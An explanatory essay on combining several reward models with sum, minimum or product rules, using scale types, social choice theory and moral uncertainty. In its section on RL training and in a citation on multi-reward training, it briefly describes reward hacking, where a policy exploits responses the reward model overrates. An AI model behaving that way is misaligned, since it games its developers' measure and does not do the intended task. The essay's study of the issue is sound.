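# What sum, minimum and product rules assume about the reward models they combine

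## What happens when several reward models are combined into one score?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score, with higher scores for better responses. Developers use these scores to train language models to produce responses that score well. They often care about more than one thing, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, or what a utilitarian would approve of and what a believer in strict moral rules would. They can then train a separate reward model for each and merge the scores with a combining rule, a function that turns several scores into one. Three such rules are to add the scores, keep the lowest, or multiply them. These operations can be applied to any numbers, but whether the result is meaningful depends on what information the scores carry.

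### From preference labels to a trained model

A prompt is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response is the text the model returns. The model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the user sees one response sampled from that distribution. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, such a distribution is called a "policy". Here the policy is the language model in training.

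Reward models are trained on comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one with a preference label. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) uses two public datasets from the AI company Anthropic, with about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. Each item has the opening of a conversation, two candidates for the assistant's last turn, and a label. The annotator can also be a language model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that researchers introduced this approach to depend less on costly human labels.

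The reward model, usually a language model itself, learns from these labels to score the preferred response above the other. The labels record only which of two responses is better, not the correct score for either, so the scale of the scores has to come from the statistical model that links scores to labels.

Reinforcement learning comes last in the sequence that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) lays out, after ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and the training of the reward model. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO) shifts probability toward those that scored well. The standard objective has two terms:

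$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward model, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_0$ the model before this stage of training. The first term is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which averages, over the policy's current responses, the logarithm of how many times likelier each response is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_0$. Without the penalty, the policy would drift toward responses the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking, and would lose much of what it learned in earlier training.

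Best-of-$n$ selection uses a reward model without further training. It samples $n$ responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. *SCAN* (2025), a study of models that score mathematical solutions step by step, includes a version that keeps the solution whose lowest step score is highest. Best-of-$n$ selection needs only a ranking of the candidates, while reinforcement learning also responds to the size of the gaps between their scores.

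### Why someone would train one reward model per principle

Training on several rewards at once is now common. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists well-known cases from 2025: QwQ, whose developers combined automatic checkers for mathematics and code with general reward models, and Kimi k1.5, whose developers added a length reward with an explicit weight. These are engineering compromises between things the developers want. In the moral case, the developer instead combines rewards because they don't know which standard is right.

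Philosophers use the term moral uncertainty for being unsure which moral principles are right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces it with the example of Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the facts but still doesn't know whether she has a duty to give the money away, because she is unsure how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. In another of the book's examples, Jane would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral weight, but finds the opposite view plausible too. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so ordering the foie gras seems wrong in some sense. Choosing the risotto for this reason is moral hedging, which means acting on several principles at once because one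 is unsure which is right.

Jane's case is easy because no view counts against the risotto. For harder cases, MacAskill and colleagues assign each moral theory a credence, a degree of belief between zero and one, and rate each option's "choiceworthiness", the strength of the reasons for choosing it, under each theory. By default, they recommend the option with the highest credence-weighted average, provided that the credences are well defined and the ratings carry enough information, within each theory and between theories, for an average to make sense.

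This method extends easily to reward models: a developer can train one on preference labels for each principle, treat its score as that principle's choiceworthiness, and use the credences as weights. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) writes the general framework in this form, with each ethical theory a function from actions to real numbers and credences that sum to one. The paper also lets a credence represent the share of a population that holds a theory, so the same mathematics applies to both a divided public and a single undecided person. It sets aside how each theory's exact numbers arise, but that question cannot be ignored for reward models, because their scores are whatever training produced.

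Several groups have built parts of this for language models. An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason within a given framework (utilitarian, deontological or virtue-ethical) on material derived from 680 ambiguous moral scenarios. Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, trained classifiers for five moral values, including care, fairness and loyalty, and used each classifier's output between 0 and 1 as a reward. Their stated goal is a sum of these rewards weighted by a user's moral profile, but they pursue it by having a separate language model for each value write an answer and another model merge the answers. The closest match is Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*. He had GPT-3.5-Turbo compare pairs of responses on a dozen or so principles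 such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, trained one preference model on each set of labels, and used the combined score as the reward for PPO.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) is a precursor from outside language models. It put agents on small simulated boards where a runaway trolley will hit some number of people unless the agent diverts it onto a bystander. The utilitarian reward counted everyone harmed, while the deontological reward counted only those the agent harmed by acting. Ecoffet and Lehman first considered summing the rewards, weighted by credence in each theory. But if one theory is measured in "utils" and the other in "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight just because its numbers are larger. They saw no clear way to put such different theories on a common scale, so they turned to voting.

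Both voting schemes had flaws. The first gave each theory an equal budget of votes to allocate freely, and the theory with the higher credence won a single trolley decision regardless of how many people were on the track. The second divided each theory's values by their typical spread. The number of people then mattered, but adding a "doomsday" action that was never the best option under either theory changed many decisions from diverting the trolley to doing nothing.

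### The three combining rules

Suppose $n$ reward models give a response the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$. The rules are

$$f_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i \qquad\quad f_{\min}=\min_i\, r_i \qquad\quad f_{\text{prod}}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i$$

where the weights $w_i$ can be credences.

In general no policy maximizes every reward at once. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) describes the weighted sum as the dominant practical way to handle this. A weighted sum lets a gain on one property offset a loss on another. Wang and colleagues give a case where this seems bad. One response has a 90% chance of beating a reference answer on each of two properties, while another has a 99% chance on one property and only 45% on the other. The raw scores add up to the same total for both responses, although someone who wants both properties would surely choose the first. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced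 Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general complaint that very different profiles of scores can give the same combined score, and that training then pushes on whichever dimension is easiest to raise.

The minimum rule gives a response the lowest score it receives from any of the reward models, and does not use credences. Williams compares the rule to the political philosophy of John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off, and warns that it can make a policy too cautious. The minimum is also used with ensembles, which are groups of reward models that all estimate the same quantity. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes how developers take the average or the minimum of an ensemble's scores to guard against error in any one model. The case for comparing scores is weaker with a utilitarian and a deontological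 reward model, because they measure different things.

The product falls in proportion when any one score falls, so a score near zero sharply lowers the product. The scores must be positive, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive one. Williams uses the $n$-th root of the product, which ranks responses in the same order. Credences can be included as exponents on the scores.

Even in a small example, the rules can favor different responses. Suppose a user asks for help with a reassuring letter to a sick relative. Response A is warm and leaves out a piece of bad news, while response B is a little less comforting and includes it. One reward model represents a principle of welfare and the other a principle of honesty.

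| | Welfare model | Honesty model | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Response B | 3 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 2.8 | 8.4 |

The sum, with both weights at 1, ranks A above B, while the minimum and the product rank B above A. B scores 1 point lower than A on welfare and 0.8 points higher on honesty, so its sum is 0.2 points lower. Using credences of one half as the weights would halve both totals and leave A ahead. The minimum depends only on honesty, which is the lower score for both responses, and B scores higher on it. B also has the higher product, because it has three quarters of A's welfare score and 1.4 times A's honesty score, and $0.75 \times 1.4 = 1.05$.

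Williams trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with seven combining rules, including sum, minimum and product. The differences in how often GPT-4-Turbo preferred the trained models' answers were indistinguishable from noise. This may be partly because some of Williams's principles drew fairly strongly correlated feedback. If all the scores are positive and every reward model scores one response above another, all three rules do too. The choice of rule may matter more to a person hedging between ethical theories, who is interested in exactly the prompts where the theories disagree.

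### Scales and what they leave open

What we can conclude from comparing scores of 4 and 3, if anything, depends on their scale. The usual classification of scales goes back to Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He sorted scales by the ways one can change all the numbers and still have them serve their purpose. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, call such a change an admissible transformation. It replaces every number $s$ by $\varphi(s)$ and loses none of the information that the numbers carried.

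| Scale | Everyday example | Admissible transformations | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Positions in a race | Any strictly increasing $\varphi$ | Order |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | $\varphi(s)=as+b$, with $a>0$ | Order and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Length | $\varphi(s)=as$, with $a>0$ | Those, and ratios of the values themselves |
| Absolute | Number of people in a room | Only $\varphi(s)=s$ | Everything |

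From the positions in a race one learns who beat whom and nothing about the margins. Temperature carries more. The rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice the rise from 10 to 20, and in Fahrenheit the same two rises are 36 and 18 degrees, again two to one. But an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, a mistake that *Measurement in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses as a warning. In Fahrenheit the two readings are 140 and 86, and the doubling has gone. It came from where Celsius happens to put its zero. Length has a real zero, so a plank twice as long in inches is twice as long in centimetres. With counts there isn't even a unit to choose. (Stevens himself filed counting under ratio scales; Suppes and Zinnes give it a class of its own.)

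A verdict is meaningful if it stays the same under every admissible transformation, which is any way of re-expressing the scores that preserves their information. For example, "twice as long" is meaningful, but "twice as hot" is not when temperature is measured in Celsius. When a combining rule judges response A better than response B, the test is whether A still wins after each reward model's scores are re-expressed in any of these ways. With two reward models, whether their scores may be transformed differently depends on which comparisons between the models carry information. Social choice theory has classified the possibilities in detail.

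Suppes and Zinnes point out that numbers alone do not determine their scale type. A 4, for example, might be a finishing position or a length in metres, so one has to know what relations among the measured things the numbers represent.

Psychologists constantly average ordinal data, which breaks Stevens's own rules about scales. He granted that the practice is often useful and saw little point in banning it, though he advised caution about the conclusions. A developer could similarly argue that adding reward scores is acceptable if the trained model behaves well, even if it breaks those rules. That defence works where the developer can check the result independently. Moral hedging mostly lacks such a check, because a person who could tell which response was right would have no need to hedge.

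With scores of (4, 2) for A and (3, 2.8) for B, A wins narrowly under the sum, and B wins under the minimum and the product. Which of these results would hold after a harmless change in how the scores are expressed?

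## How does social choice theory classify what can be compared?

Whether A keeps its narrow win under the sum depends partly on whether the welfare model's scores can be compared with the honesty model's. Economists met this problem when they tried to combine many people's preferences into one ranking for society. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rankings, took its modern form in Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) then opened up the question of what information about people a ranking may use.

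### Sen's framework, with reward models in place of people

Arrow's rules take only a ranking of the options from each person. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, describes how Sen extended this input to include numbers. Each person $i$ has a number $u(x,i)$ for each social state $x$, which is a description of how society might be. The full table of these numbers is called a profile. A "social welfare functional" is a rule that takes a profile and returns one ranking of the states.

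The numbers in a profile may look more precise than they are, so Sen required the functional to return the same ranking for any two profiles that carry the same information. If utilities are only ordinal, for instance, the functional must treat a person with utilities 1, 2 and 3 for three states the same as one with 1, 2 and 300. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) presents such requirements as informational constraints, which make certain kinds of information "inadmissible" in a judgement about welfare.

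The numbers in this framework need not be utilities. In *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, d’Aspremont and Gevers (2002) mention life expectancy and people's sets of opportunities as alternatives to utility, and describe the framework as part of multi-objective decision theory. It applies equally well to reward models. Each person becomes a reward model, each social state becomes a response to one given prompt, and $u(x,i)$ becomes $r_i(y)$, the score of response $y$ under model $i$. The functional then outputs the ranking of responses by combined score.

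An information basis is a set of admissible transformations $\varphi=(\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n)$, with one function for each reward model. Write $\mathbf r(A)$ for the list of A's scores and $\varphi(\mathbf r(A))$ for the same list after each model's function has changed its score. A combining rule $f$ gives meaningful verdicts on that basis if, for every profile, every admissible $\varphi$ and any two responses A and B,

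$$f(\mathbf r(A))\ge f(\mathbf r(B))\iff f(\varphi(\mathbf r(A)))\ge f(\varphi(\mathbf r(B))).$$

In the example of the letter to a sick relative, A scores 4 on welfare and 2 on honesty, while B scores 3 and 2.8. If doubling the honesty scores alone is admissible, the totals become 8 for A and 8.6 for B. B now ranks higher, so the sum's earlier ranking of A above B was not meaningful. If both models' scores must be doubled together, the totals become 12 and 11.6, and A stays ahead.

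A set of functions can serve as an information basis only if it contains the inverse of each of its members, because "carrying the same information" has to work in both directions. d'Aspremont and Gevers discuss a set that fails this requirement, and credit the economist Avinash Dixit with spotting the problem. This set gives each model its own unit but shifts all the scores by the same amount, so that $s_i=a_i r_i+b$. The inverse is $r_i=s_i/a_i-b/a_i$, which is outside the set because its shift differs from model to model.

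### Seven kinds of information

Some comparisons below need a third letter, Response C, which states the bad news bluntly and scores 1 on welfare and 3.2 on honesty.

| | Welfare model | Honesty model |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 2 |
| Response B | 3 | 2.8 |
| Response C | 1 | 3.2 |

The transformations in the next table follow d'Aspremont and Gevers. Every $a$ is positive, every $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, and anything with a subscript $i$ can differ between models. All the example sentences are true of the numbers above, but an admissible transformation can make those in the last column false.

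| Information basis | Admissible transformations | A sentence with meaning | A sentence without meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, non-comparable | $\varphi_i(r_i)$ | On honesty, B scores higher than A. | On welfare, B's lead over C is twice A's lead over B. |
| Interval, non-comparable | $a_i r_i+b_i$ | On welfare, B's lead over C is twice A's lead over B. | A's lead over B on welfare is larger than B's lead over A on honesty. |
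| Ordinal, level-comparable | $\varphi(r_i)$ | A's honesty score is lower than B's welfare score. | A's lead over B on welfare is larger than B's lead over A on honesty. |
| Interval, unit-comparable | $a r_i+b_i$ | A's lead over B on welfare is larger than B's lead over A on honesty. | A's honesty score is lower than B's welfare score. |
| Interval, fully comparable | $a r_i+b$ | A's welfare score exceeds its honesty score by ten times as much as B's does. | A's welfare score is twice its honesty score. |
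| Ratio, non-comparable | $a_i r_i$ | On welfare, A scores a third higher than B. | A's honesty score is lower than B's welfare score. |
| Ratio, fully comparable | $a r_i$ | A's welfare score is twice its honesty score. | A's welfare score is exactly 4. |

The more transformations are admissible, the less information the scores carry and the harder it is for a rule to pass the test. d'Aspremont and Gevers compare the two ordinal bases by counting the situations each can distinguish. With three responses, two reward models and no ties, each model can order the responses in six ways, so there are $6\times 6=36$ distinguishable situations without comparability. With level comparability, the order of all six scores matters, so there are $6!=720$.

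Neither level comparability nor unit comparability implies the other. If levels alone are comparable, one can say that response A does worst on honesty, but not whether B's gain in honesty makes up for its loss in welfare. Comparable units make it possible to weigh that gain against the loss, but on their own they give no meaning to "where A does worst".

Full comparability on interval scales also allows slightly more comparisons than comparable levels and comparable differences combined. Adding 0.1 to every honesty score preserves the order of the six scores and every difference within a model. But A's welfare score now exceeds its honesty score by 1.9 and B's by 0.1, so A's gap is nineteen times B's instead of ten. For this reason, d'Aspremont and Gevers treat the combination of comparable levels and comparable differences as a separate, mixed basis. They also describe bases outside the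 table, including one in which each model's zero is arbitrary but its unit is fixed, so the exact size of a difference is meaningful.

The two ratio bases make intuitive sense only when all the scores have the same sign, since a ratio between a profit and a loss means little. Even in the non-comparable version, the models have something in common, because each model's zero is fixed.

### The same grid for moral theories

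MacAskill and colleagues sort moral theories in almost the same way, with $i$ standing for a moral theory and the number for an option's choiceworthiness under it. Their grid has the comparisons possible within a theory on one side and those possible between theories on the other. Two theories are unit-comparable if it makes sense to say that the difference in choiceworthiness between two options on one theory is $k$ times the difference between two options on the other. They are level-comparable if it makes sense to say that an option is more choiceworthy on one theory than some option is on the other.

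Unlike the economists' list, the grid has a row for preorders, which leave some pairs of options unranked. A theory with incommensurable values might do the same, and no single choiceworthiness function can represent such a theory. A reward model trained on the theory's verdicts would still output a number for every response, so it would compare pairs that the theory leaves unranked.

Ordinal theories can't be unit-comparable, because they contain no meaningful differences to compare. Economists nevertheless call the level-comparable ordinal basis "ordinal full comparability", because everything an ordinal scale measures is then comparable. MacAskill and colleagues treat three combinations in depth: interval theories with comparable units, interval theories with no comparability, and ordinal theories with no comparability. They match the method to the information available, using credence-weighted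 averages for the first case and something closer to a vote for the third. They consider missing comparisons, between theories or within them, the most serious problem for an approach based on expected choiceworthiness.

They set level comparability aside to keep the project manageable, but note that the philosophers Christian Tarsney and Ron Aboodi have studied it for ordinal theories. This omission matters when choosing between the three combining rules, because the minimum rule compares levels. A person can also be unsure between theories that belong in different rows of the grid. Similarly, a developer might combine a reward model that counts broken rules with another trained on pairwise preferences, and their scores may not be of the same scale type.

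### What order alone cannot do

Arrow's theorem concerns the poorest basis, ordinal scores without comparability. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, states it for Sen's functionals. Translated to at least two reward models and at least three responses, it involves four conditions:

- The rule returns a ranking for every possible profile of scores (unrestricted domain).
- If every reward model scores one response above another, the rule ranks it higher too (weak Pareto).
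- How the rule ranks two responses depends only on the scores of those two (independence).
- There is no single reward model whose ranking the rule always copies (non-dictatorship).

No rule can satisfy all four if it has to treat the scores as ordinal and non-comparable.

Majority voting can break the first condition, as a familiar example shows. Suppose three reward models rank three new responses, X, Y and Z. The first model ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three models put X above Y, two put Y above Z, and two put Z above X, so the majority votes form a cycle and give no ranking. Roberts traces the example to Condorcet in 1785. Arrow showed that every other method based on order alone also breaks one of the conditions.

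A developer who wants to hedge can hardly drop non-dictatorship, because a dictatorial rule follows one reward model on every prompt. The moral equivalent is acting on a single favored theory, which MacAskill and colleagues reject as an answer to moral uncertainty. Dropping weak Pareto would mean sometimes preferring a response that is worse or no better by every principle.

The sum, minimum and product rules all satisfy independence, because each computes a response's combined score from that response's own scores, so C can't affect how A compares with B. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) give the general result in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. On an unrestricted domain, a functional ranks responses by applying one fixed ranking to their lists of scores exactly when it satisfies independence and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference requires that two responses with identical scores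 under every model rank equally.

The remaining option is to relax the unrestricted domain condition. Reward models for related principles may never disagree in some of the ways the theorem allows, and the conflict can disappear if the set of profiles is narrow enough. But the developer would need to know in advance which disagreements won't occur on prompts that users haven't written yet.

### Why interval scales do not help on their own

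Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's theorem still applies when reward models output numbers, unless the gaps between those numbers are comparable between models. If each reward model has its own interval scale, the four conditions can't all hold.

The reason takes only some algebra. The multiplier $a_i$ and the constant $b_i$ are two free choices for each model, enough to turn any two different scores into any other two in the same order. To move scores $u$ and $v$ to $u'$ and $v'$, set

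$$a_i=\frac{v'-u'}{v-u},\qquad b_i=u'-a_i u,$$

and $a_i$ will be positive whenever the order is the same. The honesty scores of A and B, for example, are 2 and 2.8. Multiplying by 125 and subtracting 250 turns them into 0 and 100. On welfare, subtracting 3 turns 4 and 3 into 1 and 0.

| | Welfare before | Honesty before | Welfare after | Honesty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
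| Response B | 3 | 2.8 | 0 | 100 |

Before the change, A leads by 1 point on welfare and B leads by 0.8 on honesty. Afterwards, A's lead is the same, but B's is 100. A rule that respects the information basis must rank A and B the same way in both cases. By the same reasoning, it must also rank them that way when A leads by 100 on welfare and B leads by 1 on honesty.

Interval scales carry more information than order alone, but the difference shows only with a third response. The change moves C's honesty score from 3.2 to 150, and B's lead over A on honesty is still twice C's lead over B, at 100 against 50. Under independence, the rule cannot use this ratio when it ranks A and B. Roberts gives the same explanation, that comparing intervals within one person's scale involves at least three states and independence limits the rule to two.

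Blackorby and Bossert give a compact version of the general argument. If each reward model orders A and B the same way in two profiles, we can rescale the first profile, one model at a time, until its scores for A and B equal those in the second. (If a model scores them equally, a shift is enough.) Invariance means the rescaling does not change the verdict. Independence means the verdict is the same in any two profiles with the same scores for A and B. So the original profiles must give the same verdict, even though they share only each model's ordering of A and B. The rule therefore uses only these orderings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

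The sum, minimum and product therefore all need more than separate interval scales. All three satisfy weak Pareto and independence, provided that the product is restricted to positive scores, and none is a dictatorship, assuming that the sum has at least two positive weights. The additional requirement isn't the same for all three.

The proof depends on being free to choose both the zero and the multiplier. On a ratio scale the zero is fixed and only the multiplier can change, and no multiplier turns 4 and 3 into 1 and 0. Baccelli highlights a possibility result that he thinks social choice theorists have undervalued. When scores are positive and on unrelated ratio scales, some rules satisfy weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, including products of powers of the scores.

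### Do the theorems show that comparisons are necessary?

These results allow a rule to avoid both comparing people's welfare and having a dictator if it gives up independence. Most social choice theorists now accept this, though in the 1970s many thought the results forced a choice between welfare comparisons and a dictator. Such a rule could award points for a response's position in each model's ranking, as the Borda count does, or rescale each model's scores so that its lowest response gets 0 and its highest gets 1. Changing the zero and unit of each model's scores separately then doesn't affect the result, and no model is a dictator.

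Baccelli agrees that such rules refute the original claim but argues that a broader one survives, because these rules also compare something between individuals. On welfare, C scores lowest and A highest, while on honesty the order is reversed. Under both models, B stands two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. Changing each model's zero and unit separately does not alter this fraction, so it is meaningful to say that B stands equally high under both, even though this basis is officially called "non-comparable". Ratio scales also preserve percentage differences, so B has 25% less welfare than A and 40% more honesty whatever the units.

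Baccelli's revised claim is that an acceptable rule must compare either people's welfare or some other data about them, such as how many options each person ranks below a given one. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had already considered a version of this claim and doubted that it was "very profound", since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli answers that the claim explains why giving up independence helps at all, because the other options then supply data to compare. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about how to describe it.

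A rule that scores each response in isolation can't use the other responses in this way. For reward models, I think this restriction matters more than the description that reveals it.

It is an ethical question whether we should compare ranks or fractions of a range between a welfare principle and an honesty principle, and Baccelli leaves it to be argued case by case.

Roberts also distinguishes two reasons a comparison may be missing. There may be no fact about whether one person gains more than another, or there may be a fact that nobody has gathered evidence on. In the second case, he argues, one can try to estimate the missing information. Labels collected separately for each principle contain no comparison between principles. A developer has a reason to ask annotators for that comparison if they think it exists, but not if they think it is meaningless.

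### Is invariance the right test?

Sen himself pointed out a weakness in the test. If everyone's welfare number doubles, everyone may really be better off, or someone may have halved the unit of measurement. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, quote Sen's observation, from a 1977 lecture, that invariance treats the two cases alike. Ignoring a change of unit is reasonable, but it is a much stronger claim that a real change in everyone's welfare could never affect how the options rank.

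Morreau and Weymark give an example with two people, whose welfare is 40 and 70 in state $x$ and 50 and 50 in state $y$. Society ranks the states by total welfare as long as everyone has at least 25, and otherwise by the welfare of the worst-off person.

| | State $x$ | State $y$ | Minimum acceptable | Better state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original situation | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | $x$, by total |
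| Everyone's welfare really halves | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | 25 | $y$, by worst-off |
| The unit then halves as well | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 50 | $y$, by worst-off |

The first and last rows have the same welfare numbers but opposite verdicts, both of them sensible. Sen's functional can't produce both verdicts, because its only input is the welfare numbers. A developer might well want a rule like this, which adds up the scores unless a response falls below some minimum standard of honesty.

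Roberts shows that the restriction limits the choice of rule even with full comparability on interval scales. If a rule counts the scores (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good, it must also count (10, 10) as equal to (9, 12) and to (6, 18), because changing the zero and unit of both scores in the same way turns each comparison into the others. The rule therefore can't become more averse to inequality as the inequality grows.

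Morreau and Weymark address this by making the scales part of the input. Independence then applies only between profiles on the same scales, and invariance applies only when the numbers and the scales change together. In *Ethics without Numbers*, Jacob Nebel goes further and replaces the numbers with the properties they represent. In *Utils and Shmutils*, he traces the restrictive results to the simple mistake of applying the rule to bare numbers, such as 1 and 2, instead of quantities, such as 1 util and 2 utils.

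Under this remedy, Morreau and Weymark allow any ranking that meets the other conditions for one chosen set of scales, even if the utilities are ordinal and non-comparable. Invariance only determines how to rewrite the rule for other scales. A developer could therefore choose the sum for the scales the reward models happen to have. But a scale in their sense includes an interpretation of its numbers, as when a grade of A on a course stands for outstanding mastery and independence. The developer would have to explain what a 4 from the welfare model means, what a 2 from the honesty model means, and why it makes sense to add them. d'Aspremont and Gevers warn that thoughtful people can disagree about such choices and that the formal theory will hardly settle the matter for them. The objection to using invariance to eliminate all but a handful of rules is a good one, but it doesn't justify adding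 scores that nobody has interpreted.

A trained reward model is frozen. It returns the same score every time for the same prompt and response, and nobody is going to multiply its honesty scores by 125. A practitioner may therefore object that a verdict shouldn't have to hold under changes that never happen. The sum of two fixed functions is indeed another fixed function, and a developer can train a policy on it and adjust the weights until the policy behaves well. But the comparison between welfare and honesty then comes from the developer's judgement of the behavior, not from the scores.

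The better reply is that the admissible transformations represent other networks that training could have produced. Suppose a second training run on the same honesty labels produces a network whose scores are all 10 points higher. The ranking of responses and the margins between them are unchanged. The minimum and the product both favored B with the original network. With the new one, A scores 4 and 12 while B scores 3 and 12.8, so the minimum (4 against 3) and the product (48 against 38.4) both favor A. If the two networks fit the labels equally well, the labels give no reason to choose one result over the other, however stable each network is after training. If the labels do rule out the second network, the practitioner is right to ignore it.

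## What does preference training fix about a reward score?

Two honesty networks whose scores differ by a constant 10 points fit preference labels equally well, because the predicted labels depend only on the difference between two responses' scores. The labels can therefore determine only those differences.

### Only gaps within a prompt enter the loss

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, it assumes that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

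$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two scores are equal. Training maximizes the probability of the observed labels by minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$ over all labelled pairs, where $y^+$ is the preferred response.

Adding a constant $C(x)$ to every score for prompt $x$ doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. No amount of preference data can therefore determine $C(x)$. The constant can also differ between prompts, for example +10 for the letter to the sick relative and −3 for a question about tax, so a score of 4 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't show which response is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that only score differences have an interpretation.

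An arbitrary zero can change which policy is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If every step earns 2 points more, the agent gains 1 point per step and does best by never arriving. The predicted preferences between stretches of equal length are the same in both versions. A language model that receives one score per response avoids this problem, but a combining rule that depends on the zero has a similar one.

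The gaps themselves are another matter. Suppose annotators judge the same pair many times and prefer $y_1$ in a proportion $p$ of cases. For a score gap $d$, the average loss is $-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d)$. Its slope is $\sigma(d)-p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, which gives

$$d=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The difference between two scores is the log-odds, or logit, of the preference. In the letter example, A's 1-point lead on welfare means about 73% of welfare labels would favor A. B's 0.8-point lead on honesty means about 69% of honesty labels would favor B.

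### Why mistakes carry information

Annotators who sometimes err reveal more than annotators who never do. An infallible annotator gives the same label whether A is slightly or vastly better than B. If errors become rarer as the gap widens, the error rate measures the gap.

Knox and colleagues show that when annotators make no errors, their preferences don't reveal how large the differences in reward are. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the win is 11, and −0.5 if the win is 9, so the agent should gamble only in the first case. An annotator who ranks the three outcomes perfectly puts the win first, safety second and the loss last in both cases, so the labels can't show which action is right.

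In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out how much about a reward function various kinds of data leave undetermined, even when the data are unlimited. Their agents earn a reward at each step, and the (discounted) total over a whole sequence of steps, called a trajectory, corresponds to the score of a response. "Noisy" below means that errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula at a known noise level.

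| Unlimited data | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behavior, including empty ones | Nothing, for steps that can occur |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | One constant, added to every total |
| Noiseless comparisons of any stretches | The unit at least; at most, any change to the step rewards that keeps their order and their zero |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | A constant and the unit at least, and possibly more |
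| Noiseless choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | A constant and the unit, and nothing else |

The first row has no arbitrary zero because an empty stretch has a reward of exactly zero, so comparisons with it fix the zero point. Ordinary preference data for language models include no such comparison, although a chosen reference response could serve the same purpose. The second row is closer to language models, but Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between trajectories with different starting points, which leaves one undetermined constant shared by all trajectories. Annotators of language models compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own undetermined constant.

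The lotteries in the last row are gambles between outcomes. On welfare, A, B and C (the blunt letter) score 4, 3 and 1. Someone with these values would be indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of C, since $\tfrac23\times4+\tfrac13\times1=3$. This indifference places B two thirds of the way from C to A without relying on errors, but it assumes that people choose by expected value on that scale.

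Skalse and colleagues warn that the results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal differences in this way.

### Where the unit comes from

The noise level matters as much as its form. If the preference probability is $\sigma\big((r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/T\big)$, a higher temperature $T$ makes the choices more random, and doubling $T$ has the same effect as halving every reward gap. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), simulated annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time at $T=1$ and 75% at $T=2$.

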